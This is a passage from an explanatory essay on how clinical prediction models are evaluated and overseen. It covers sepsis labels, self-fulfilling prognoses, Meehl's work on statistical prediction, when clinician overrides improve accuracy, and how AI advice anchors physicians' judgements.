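Yang and colleagues propose that developers state the stage of care at which a model is meant to help, then test it with the information available at that stage. For a model used before doctors recognize a condition, developers choose a recorded event, such as a note or a test order, to stand in for the doctor's suspicion, and repeat the analysis with other stand-ins. The choice matters because clinicians may enter a note late or order a lactate test as part of a routine protocol. Treatment usually comes after suspicion, and a diagnosis code may come days later.

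A claim that a model recognises a change before staff do needs more evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read the record at set times and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected course of recovery. The reviewers would see only what was available at each time, without the model's output. For example, after a pancreas operation, they might see no departure at 06:00 but see one at 12:00, and the surgeon might order a scan at 20:00.

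An alert at 15:00 came after the change was recognisable and five hours before the scan was ordered. An alert at 04:00 came before the change was recognisable, so it was a forecast. An alert at 10:00 could have come before or after, because the change became recognisable at some point between the two reviews. Timing alone is not enough to judge the model, since a model that sent an alert for every patient would always be early. The reviewers' judgments therefore also serve to check the model's accuracy and count its false alarms.

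Yang and colleagues propose this method but report no data from using it. The method also cannot show when a doctor first became worried. A nurse who feels uneasy may check a pulse more often, and those extra readings enter the record before any order or note. Removing orders from the inputs therefore does not remove all traces of suspicion.

A model that depends on staff activity can still be useful after doctors have begun to investigate, for example in ranking patients by urgency. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing it with a model trained on scans or physiology. If a doctor's actions imply low risk but the scan implies high risk, someone should review the case. It is dangerous to move such a model to an earlier stage of care, or to a hospital where staff are too busy to order the tests, because the inputs it needs may be missing where patients most need help.

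### Labels that record care

Developers also need to know which past patients had sepsis, and no single test can show this. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* calls the task inherently difficult. The Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic's second version uses for training, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, starting close to the time of the culture. They counted organ function as worsening if the patient's score rose by two points on a standard scale.

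Half of this definition of sepsis depends on what staff did, such as taking cultures and giving antibiotics. A man whose sepsis goes unnoticed and who never receives antibiotics is recorded as a patient without sepsis. If the model flags him, the alert counts as a false alarm, even though he is the patient an early warning should find. A woman whose kidneys are failing for another reason may count as a case of sepsis because a cautious doctor took cultures and gave her antibiotics. The model therefore learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis, a group that only partly overlaps with the patients who have it.

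Once alerts are live, they can also affect the labels. An alert may lead a doctor to take cultures and start antibiotics, which can cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which counts against a large effect. But their hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the earlier sepsis figures may have been distorted in the same way.

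The definition of sepsis also determines the recorded time of onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicts sepsis four hours before that time could therefore alert three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians may act more slowly at the bedside than when reading a case description. In the Michigan records, where Kamran and colleagues used other definitions of sepsis, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met.

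The same model can score better or worse under different definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition for American quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the public health definition. The median onset was 5.8, 4.1 and 1.7 hours after arrival, respectively. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but ranked patients best under the quality-reporting definition, whose onset time depends on abnormal signs and organ function rather than on a culture or antibiotics.

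Diagnosis codes also depend on decisions by the people who write and code the record. Hospitals usually assign them after the patient has left, so they are a poor guide to when an illness began. They also change with staff attention. For example, a campaign to find sepsis may lead doctors to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if care has not improved. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, compared with 0.63 in an outside test that used a quality-reporting definition. The hospitals also differed, so the difference in labels may explain only part of the gap.

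Surgical complication grades often depend on treatment. The widely used Clavien–Dindo scale ranks a complication by the treatment it required, so similar leaks can receive different grades if one surgeon drains the leak and another only watches it. Consensus definitions of a leak after pancreas surgery and of liver failure after liver surgery refer to fixed days after the operation. Yang and colleagues warn that the recorded time of a complication may therefore be days after staff first became concerned. A model that predicts the grade before the recorded time may still do so after the surgeon has noticed the problem.

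Testing a model against several definitions of a condition shows how much its measured accuracy depends on the label. Running the model without showing its alerts to staff keeps the alerts from changing the labels. Expert review of individual records comes closer to a true diagnosis but costs far more. Reviewers are still limited to what staff measured and wrote down, so if nobody took a culture from a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed, they have no result to review. Agreement between reviewers also does not prove that they are right.

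### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Treatment can also change the outcome a model is supposed to predict. Many people whose hearts have been restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors estimate each patient's chance of recovery, and if it seems poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. Almost all patients whose life support is withdrawn then die.

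Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients on life support will not recover, but 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw support from all 100 and all die, the records will show 100 correct predictions, with nothing to distinguish the 20 patients who would have recovered from the other 80.

This is a self-fulfilling prediction, meaning that it leads to actions that help bring about the predicted outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* applies the term to both groups. The prediction changed the outcome for the 20 patients who would otherwise have survived. The other 80 would have died of their injury anyway, so it changed only how they died. The doctors cannot learn from either group whether the prediction was right.

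*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examines whether patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support might have recovered. Of 2,391 people in a coma after resuscitation, 1,431 died this way. A panel of 38 experts reviewed the deaths and judged that 913 of these patients, or 64%, had had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, so this does not mean that all 913 would have recovered. The estimates also cannot be checked, because no one can know what would have happened if treatment had continued. The study concerns doctors' decisions in general, but a model trained on these records would learn that all 1,431 patients had a fatal condition.

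Very low error rates in this field need the same caution. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study of a guideline method for predicting poor recovery, in which no patient with two unfavourable findings was a false positive (a patient who recovers despite a poor prognosis). Patients whose life support has been withdrawn have almost no chance of recovering, so this result is informative only to the extent that doctors kept treating patients after a poor prognosis.

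Delaying the prognosis and keeping the doctor who makes it out of the decision to withdraw life support can reduce the problem. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, has doctors assess the prognosis no earlier than 72 hours after patients enter the trial. The assessing doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Staff may not withdraw life support before 72 hours, with few exceptions, such as an advance directive or irreversible organ failure. This gives some patients who would otherwise have died time to wake up. But if doctors still withdraw life support from everyone with a poor prognosis at 72 hours, the predictions made at that point remain untested.

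### Why accuracy can rise while patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. In the paper's example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients it helps most.

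In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second live for six months. If only the first group receives it, the number in the second group who live that long falls to 20. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would see an improvement, although 20 more people had died within six months.

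Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the new rule divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, so only one group's treatment changes. A higher AUROC can mean that patients with a good prognosis are doing even better or that patients with a poor prognosis are doing even worse, so the hospital must know whose treatment changed and in which direction. Their simulations produced harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, some with an AUROC gain of more than 0.1. They leave more complex features and treatment rules to future work.

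Calibration can fail as a safety check in a different way. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if using it did not change outcomes, either because no treatment changed or because the changes had no effect. If a model gives each of the 100 coma patients an 80% risk of death and all of them die after withdrawal, it appears to underestimate the risk. An analyst who corrected the prediction to 100% would build the effect of withdrawal into the next one.

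*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) traces how a hypothetical model's predictions change over several years. The model predicts survival in patients with severe lung failure, and doctors use it to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients with less than a 10% chance of survival do not qualify. The model gives a patient with a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save them, but the hospital cannot tell because it has not given any of them ECMO.

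### Good warnings that look false

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours, so that doctors can give fluids and hydrocortisone in time. Suppose the model correctly estimates a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and treatment halves that risk. Then 20 patients develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, and a more effective treatment would make the apparent error larger.

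A hospital could respond to a model's falling accuracy by abandoning a useful warning, or by retraining the model on the treated patients. The retrained model might then predict a 20% risk for patients whose risk would be 40% without treatment, and staff who trusted it might stop treating them. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff nearly always follow it and the predicted event becomes rarer, the model's accuracy may be falling because the advice is helping to prevent the event. This pattern isn't proof, because the patients and other parts of their care may also have changed.

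Effective alerts seem unlikely to have contributed to the low AUROC of 0.63 in an early external test of the first version of Epic's model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such alerts could help account for results like this one, but according to Kamran and colleagues, the test had already excluded the stays in which the model could have triggered an alert.

### Trials and causal estimates

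The most direct way to test whether a model helps is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns some wards, hospitals or teams to have access to the model and others to work without it. Researchers then compare patient outcomes between the two groups, so a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicted does not count as a success. Comparing patients before and after launch provides weaker evidence, because staffing, treatments and the patients themselves may have changed at the same time.

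Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the hospital may have updated the model or changed its care. They also measure the effect of a whole policy, so a trial could show that a coma model increased deaths, but not which of the patients who died would have recovered. If doctors in both groups withdrew life support equally often, an equal death rate would be little evidence of whether the predictions were right.

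Models can instead estimate a patient's risk under each treatment, the two probabilities that the doctor on the surgical ward lacked. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend building such models from randomised trials where possible. Estimates from ordinary records can be wrong if the treatment decision depended on something the record omits, such as how frail a patient looked. If doctors always refused ECMO to patients with a stem-cell transplant, the records also contain no treated patients from whom to estimate its effect.

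*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the kind of decline seen in the ECMO example, but it would leave the model less data to learn from. It also would not remove the effects of doctors' own self-fulfilling judgments from before the model existed.

### What treatment a prediction assumes

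Even a prediction that matches past outcomes can mislead a doctor who does not know how those patients were treated. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If past patients received little treatment, a stronger treatment might extend this patient's life, but if they received the strongest treatment available, palliative care may be kinder.

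Nyberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a clinician who reasons perfectly but may start with a mistaken belief. The clinician first sees the prediction and revises their beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works, then uses these revised beliefs to choose a treatment. The researchers compared the patient's expected outcome with that of a patient whose clinician saw no prediction.

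A simplified calculation using figures from their simulation shows how a prediction can do harm. A patient of average weight lives 4 months without chemotherapy and one month longer for each unit of it. Past patients of that weight received 12 units on average, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. The clinician must choose between 10 and 20 units and gives the larger dose only if they expect it to add more than 5 months. It would add 10 months, so a clinician with correct beliefs gives 20 units, and the patient lives 24 months.

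Now suppose the clinician knows that untreated patients live 4 months but wrongly thinks that past patients received 30 units. From the predicted survival of 16 months, the clinician infers that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. Ten more units seem to add only 4 months, so the clinician gives the smaller dose and the patient lives 14 months. Without the prediction, the clinician would have kept the correct belief that each unit adds a month and chosen the larger dose.

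The prediction can also help a clinician who knows what past patients received but underestimates chemotherapy, because a prediction of 16 months shows that the treatment works better than the clinician expected. Nyberg and colleagues found both effects in their simulations, and the pattern held when they used up to 32 patient characteristics instead of one. When the prediction model had the wrong mathematical form, mistaken beliefs about what past patients were like could also cause harm. Better calibration does not solve the problem, since the prediction of 16 months was already accurate for the care that past patients received.

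The simulations used artificial data and linear relationships, and each clinician saw only one prediction. Real doctors do not update their beliefs with perfect logic, and they may ignore a prediction that seems odd. The simulations therefore show that harm is possible even with a careful clinician and an accurate model, but not how often it happens.

Doctors disagree about what predictions assume. In *Two Case Studies of Experience Prototyping Machine Learning Systems in the Wild*, Yang (2019) showed heart teams at three American hospitals the same two invented patients, with the same predicted survival after getting a heart pump. Some clinicians concluded that a pump would be futile, and others that they should implant it immediately, before the patient got worse. Clinicians also asked whether the predictions described what would happen despite their best efforts.

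Developers can state which treatments the patients in the training data received, as a current reporting guideline recommends. Nyberg and colleagues also suggest asking clinicians what they believe about those patients before the model is launched, simulating the decisions those beliefs would lead to, and training clinicians to correct harmful misunderstandings. They have not yet tested this approach with real clinicians.

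## What a clinician can add to a prediction

A doctor who reviews the woman's 15% risk of sepsis may have noticed something missing from her record, or may reject good advice for a poor reason. The case for giving clinicians the final say rests partly on the claim that they correct more errors than they introduce when they review a model's predictions. Psychologists tested a version of this claim long before hospitals had electronic records.

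### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome from facts about a person. A clinician can weigh the facts in their head, or someone can apply a fixed rule to the same facts, based on how often the outcome followed in the past. Meehl concluded that the rule would do at least as well as the clinician.

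*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 factors, such as having held a job, and predicted that those with at least ten points would succeed on parole. He was right about 86% of the men he expected to succeed, while two prison psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80%. Among the men expected to violate parole, Burgess was right about 51% and the psychiatrists about 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", an option Burgess's rule did not have.

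*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons between clinicians and a mechanical rule from studies of health and behaviour. According to Recht, the rule was clearly better (by about five percentage points or more) in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) counts case conferences as clinical judgment, so the finding still applies when clinicians consult colleagues. Newer models fit the same pattern. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a study of very small newborns, the clinicians' median score was 52 out of 100 and the model's was 79.

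Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible outcomes and to facts that a machine can read, and he assumed that the clinician and the machine had the same facts. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. His claim therefore covers "Will this patient develop sepsis today?" but not "What is wrong with her?" A clinician may also have to collect the facts, for example by watching a patient's face and recording what it shows. Recht points out that software can now process written notes, so machines can read more of the facts than they could in 1954. He adds that rules go out of date as patients change, and that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades.

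### The broken leg

Meehl's example of what a rule can miss is Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows that will put the chance of his going near zero, while the rule still gives 90%.

On a ward, a clinician might notice cold, mottled skin or a change in how a patient talks. Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, points out that most of what clinicians sense in this way never reaches the record. Nurses write some of it down, but inconsistently. Lee also argues that models tend to predict best when the outcome is already obvious to staff.

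Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot "broken legs", facts the rule doesn't consider that make its prediction wrong for a particular patient. But he argued that someone should count how often clinicians are right when they call a case an exception. If they are right less often than the rule in those cases, the hospital should ignore their exceptions.

Recht argues that this way of scoring favours the rule almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical data in the model's inputs, and 15 of them develop sepsis. Someone who has to answer yes or no for each patient does best by always answering no, which is correct for 85 patients. A doctor who tries to pick out the 15 with no other information will be correct for about 75 patients on average.

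The same holds for probabilities. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, squares the gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0. For these 100 patients, a prediction of 15% gives the smallest average squared gap. Recht shows that for any scoring method of this kind, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data. A rule built from past rates comes close to that prediction as long as new patients resemble earlier ones.

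But this proof only covers predictions that are the same for everyone with the same data, so it excludes a doctor who knows something the data leave out, such as a broken leg. Suppose the doctor examines all 100 patients and finds ten with mottled skin, eight of whom later develop sepsis. If the doctor predicts sepsis for those ten and no sepsis for the other 90, 91 of the predictions are right. The doctor beats the rule because of the extra fact, and if nurses recorded skin colour for every patient, a new rule could use it too.

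Recht also objects that the people a decision affects care more about their own result than about the average. This is less persuasive for the woman on the ward. Unless someone has reason to think she is an exception, the method that makes the fewest errors among patients like her also gives her the best chance. Recht's stronger point is that doctors often consider benefits that the score does not include. A doctor who explains a decision to a frightened patient does her some good, even if the prediction is no more accurate.

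### When overrides help

Meehl's test can be written as a condition. Let e be the share of cases in which the model's advice is wrong, d the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of the model's right answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones. The clinician removes e × d errors and adds (1 − e) × w, so oversight makes decisions more accurate only when

e × d > (1 − e) × w

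Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the clinician corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the clinician corrects 30 of the model's 100 errors but adds 45 new ones among its 900 right answers. That leaves 115 errors, so the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. To avoid raising the error rate, the clinician could change no more than 3.3% of the right answers to wrong ones.

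The condition gets harder to meet as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil:

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review (d = 30%, w = 5%) | Highest w at which review breaks even (d = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

For yes-or-no advice, this means asking whether more than half of the overrides are right. In the worked example, 30 of 75 (40%) are right.

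The condition counts every error equally, which is rarely appropriate in medicine. Suppose an alert leads to antibiotics and the treatment threshold is a 10% chance of sepsis. Cancelling the antibiotics then does more good than harm only if fewer than 10% of the patients whose treatment is cancelled have sepsis. In the Boston study of the Epic model, 14.5% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so a doctor who cancelled at random would be right about 85% of the time and still do more harm than good. Treating patients without an alert requires a much lower success rate, because it is worthwhile if more than 10% of those treated have sepsis.

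Overriding a prediction also takes effort. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. This extra work probably discourages overrides of both kinds, lowering d as well as w.

Few hospitals are likely to know their own values of d and w. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), researchers have studied overrides for two decades, starting with drug safety alerts, and have mostly tried to predict or audit them. Following each override to its outcome would be more informative, but if the doctor treats the patient, the treatment can hide whether the override was right.

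### Clinicians and models judging the same patients

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by collecting clinicians' predictions separately from the model's. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues did this on the general medical wards of a Toronto hospital (*Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, 2023). On weekdays, a research assistant asked doctors and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay, collecting 3,374 predictions across 960 hospital stays. The hospital had no active warning system at the time, so no alerts influenced the answers.

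The model ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.64 for the clinicians. On a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, the two were about equal. But they overlapped on only 11 of the 88 patients whom either rated high-risk. When Verma and colleagues counted a patient as high-risk if either the clinician or the model flagged them, they detected 49% of deaths and intensive care admissions. That was 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. A third of the patients flagged this way deteriorated, which met the staff's request for no more than two false alarms per true one.

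Under this arrangement, either the clinician or the model can raise an alarm. A clinician in the loop can instead cancel the model's alarm. If staff had acted only on the 11 patients whom both the clinician and the model flagged, 60% of the alarms would have been right, but staff would have caught only about 7 of the 61 deteriorations. Clinicians might have agreed with the model more often if they had seen its output, so staff would probably catch more deteriorations with a real veto. Even so, the Toronto results support adding a clinician's alarms to the model's much more than they support letting the clinician cancel the model's alarms.

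Adding human judgment to a model's prediction does not always improve it. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, triage nurses in six emergency departments predicted whether each patient would be admitted. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right in 81.6% and the model in 85.4%. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* states that combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. The model processed clinical text as well as numbers, so it may already have had much of the information the nurses noticed.

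Clinicians' judgments may also come too late to use. In *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a study of the support patients need after leaving hospital, clinicians had recorded an assessment within 24 hours of admission for only 46.7% of stays.

The value of a second opinion also depends on the kind of case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' actual choices. This advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and in those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely.

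In one experiment, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult written cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw the model's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. Because the model was wrong in about two-thirds of cases, even rather careless review would reduce errors. Physicians without the model chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so the advice may have helped, though the difference could be due to chance.

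Many of the physicians changed poor advice slightly, for example by choosing the next dose up or down, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. These nearby treatments were optimal far more often than choices further from the recommendation. A simple count of overrides would hide this difference because it would include small adjustments and complete rejections alike.

#### Skill and values

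A doctor may also override a prediction because of different values, without having any extra information. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, separate the role of values from that of information using antibiotic prescriptions for suspected urinary infections in Denmark. General practitioners have to decide whether to prescribe several days before the laboratory result arrives, so the researchers could compare each decision with a test result it had not influenced.

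In a study of antibiotic prescribing, doctors' skill could come from using facts that are also in official records, such as age and past infections, or from what they learned in the consultation, from symptoms, a urine dipstick or a microscope. More than a third of doctors made no use of the first kind. Doctors' values also matter because each prescription adds to antibiotic resistance, which harms other people. On average, doctors weighed that harm at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient. At that weight, a prescription is worthwhile only if the chance of a bacterial infection is above 56%, and a doctor who worries less about resistance will prescribe at a lower chance.

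Ribers and Ullrich then simulated three policies. The first gives doctors a prediction for each patient and leaves the decision to them. The second makes doctors care more about resistance, for instance through a tax, until total prescribing falls by the same amount. The third moves prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients and so replaces some of the doctors' decisions:

| Simulated policy | All prescriptions | Prescriptions for patients without a bacterial infection | Bacterial infections treated |
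|---|---|---|---|
| Give doctors predictions | −25.4% | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Change doctors' values | −25.4% | −33.4% | −20.0% |
| Replace some decisions | −10.0% | −25.2% | no change |

In simulations, giving doctors predictions avoided more unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions than changing their values did, and left fewer infections untreated. Leaving the decision to doctors gave the largest overall gain if society cares about antibiotic resistance at least as much as the average doctor does. If society cares much less, replacing some of their decisions is safer, because it leaves no additional infections untreated. Who should decide therefore depends on how bad resistance is, even when the doctors' skill is fully known. The simulations assume that doctors combine a prediction with their own findings according to their estimated skill and values. Experiments with misleading advice give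 reason to doubt that real doctors would combine them this well.

### Systems that outscore the physicians who use them

The dispute over the final say sharpened in August 2026, when the medical journal JAMA published an essay on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems can question a patient, suggest a diagnosis and plan treatment, a much wider job than estimating a risk of sepsis. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to do such thinking tasks better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect clinicians in or on the loop to make its performance worse.

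Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence that Emanuel and colleagues cite. An analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than AI alone. When AI alone did better, adding a person made results worse than AI alone. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and doctors losing skills they no longer practise. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

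In a study of skin disease, a system called CORA made physicians more accurate, but it was more accurate still without them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

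The same counts imply that CORA alone would have been wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so d was 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so w was about 10%. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. The physicians' final error rate was 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone.

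CORA was using Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. If physicians reviewed that version with the same d and w, their final error rate would be about 14%, twice the system's own. Physicians might learn to trust a better system more. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used advanced generative AI, so training might also narrow the gap.

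#### What the tests leave out

Tests like this measure how well someone reaches an answer from a written case, which is a hard part of medicine and one where AI has an advantage. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while the AI system's accuracy stayed about the same. This counts against the common assumption that people are needed mainly for unusual diseases.

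A written case contains only what a clinician has already asked, examined and chosen to record, so a system given that case does not have to detect that a patient is hiding something or that a blood test is missing. Comparisons of such systems with physicians can also put the physicians at a disadvantage. In one that the JAMA essay cites, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

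*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) comes closer to ordinary care. It compares the second opinions that two attending physicians and OpenAI's o1 model gave on real emergency department cases at triage, at the first assessment by a physician and at admission. At triage, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases, while the physicians did so in about half. The physicians and the model worked from the patients' records, which had gaps, and could not examine or question the patients. Narang (2026) adds that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that the exact diagnosis may matter less for these decisions.

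In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that better performance on such tasks may not make patients healthier. He cites a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients, to work with or without advice from a language model. According to ReachMD, the advice improved notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the advice and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant.

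The trial is good evidence against assuming that better plans lead to better health, at least over the 14 days it covered. It had no group treated by AI alone, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better without the clinical officers. Because failure was so rare, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that includes some of what written cases leave out. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after, and laboratory tests provided a further check. A comparison with AI alone would also need blinded assessment and laboratory tests.

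The American Medical Association defends the physician's role partly on grounds other than accuracy. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the association's chief executive, as saying that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. Patients may well prefer a human doctor, but their preference is not evidence that the doctor makes fewer mistakes.

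#### As models improve

For the sepsis alert, better models weaken the case for a general veto. The question is narrow, the model has most of the numbers the doctor has, and Meehl's evidence counts against overrides that rest only on a different reading of those numbers. The case is stronger for overrides that rest on a specific fact. If the nurse finds that a loose sensor caused the woman's fast heart rate reading, correcting the entry and recalculating the risk is unlikely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The same is true if the doctor finds pus in the wound and treats her despite a low score.

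A model could eventually receive some of these facts from cameras, better sensors or a conversation with the patient. Until then, someone has to collect them, and a doctor's time at the bedside will often improve the decision more than a second look at the score.

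## How seeing a prediction changes a clinician's judgement

Clinicians often see the model's output before they have formed their own judgement, although the override condition assumes the judgement comes first. Suppose the doctor would have put the woman's risk of sepsis at 5% after examining her. If the doctor had already read the model's estimate of 15%, the same examination might lead to an estimate of 12%. Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of an early figure on later estimates.

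Clinicians are often right to move their judgement towards a model's prediction, because a good model's output is evidence. This becomes a problem when they move just as far towards a wrong prediction as towards a right one. Automation bias, or relying too heavily on the model, leaves its errors uncorrected. Clinicians can also make the opposite error and dismiss good advice. Researchers can measure both by giving clinicians written cases or images with predictions the researchers know to be right or wrong.

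### Wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

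About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed that figure by these percentage points:

| Predictions shown | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, even though some of them highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have revealed the bias. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance, but heatmaps might still recover more than half of the lost accuracy.

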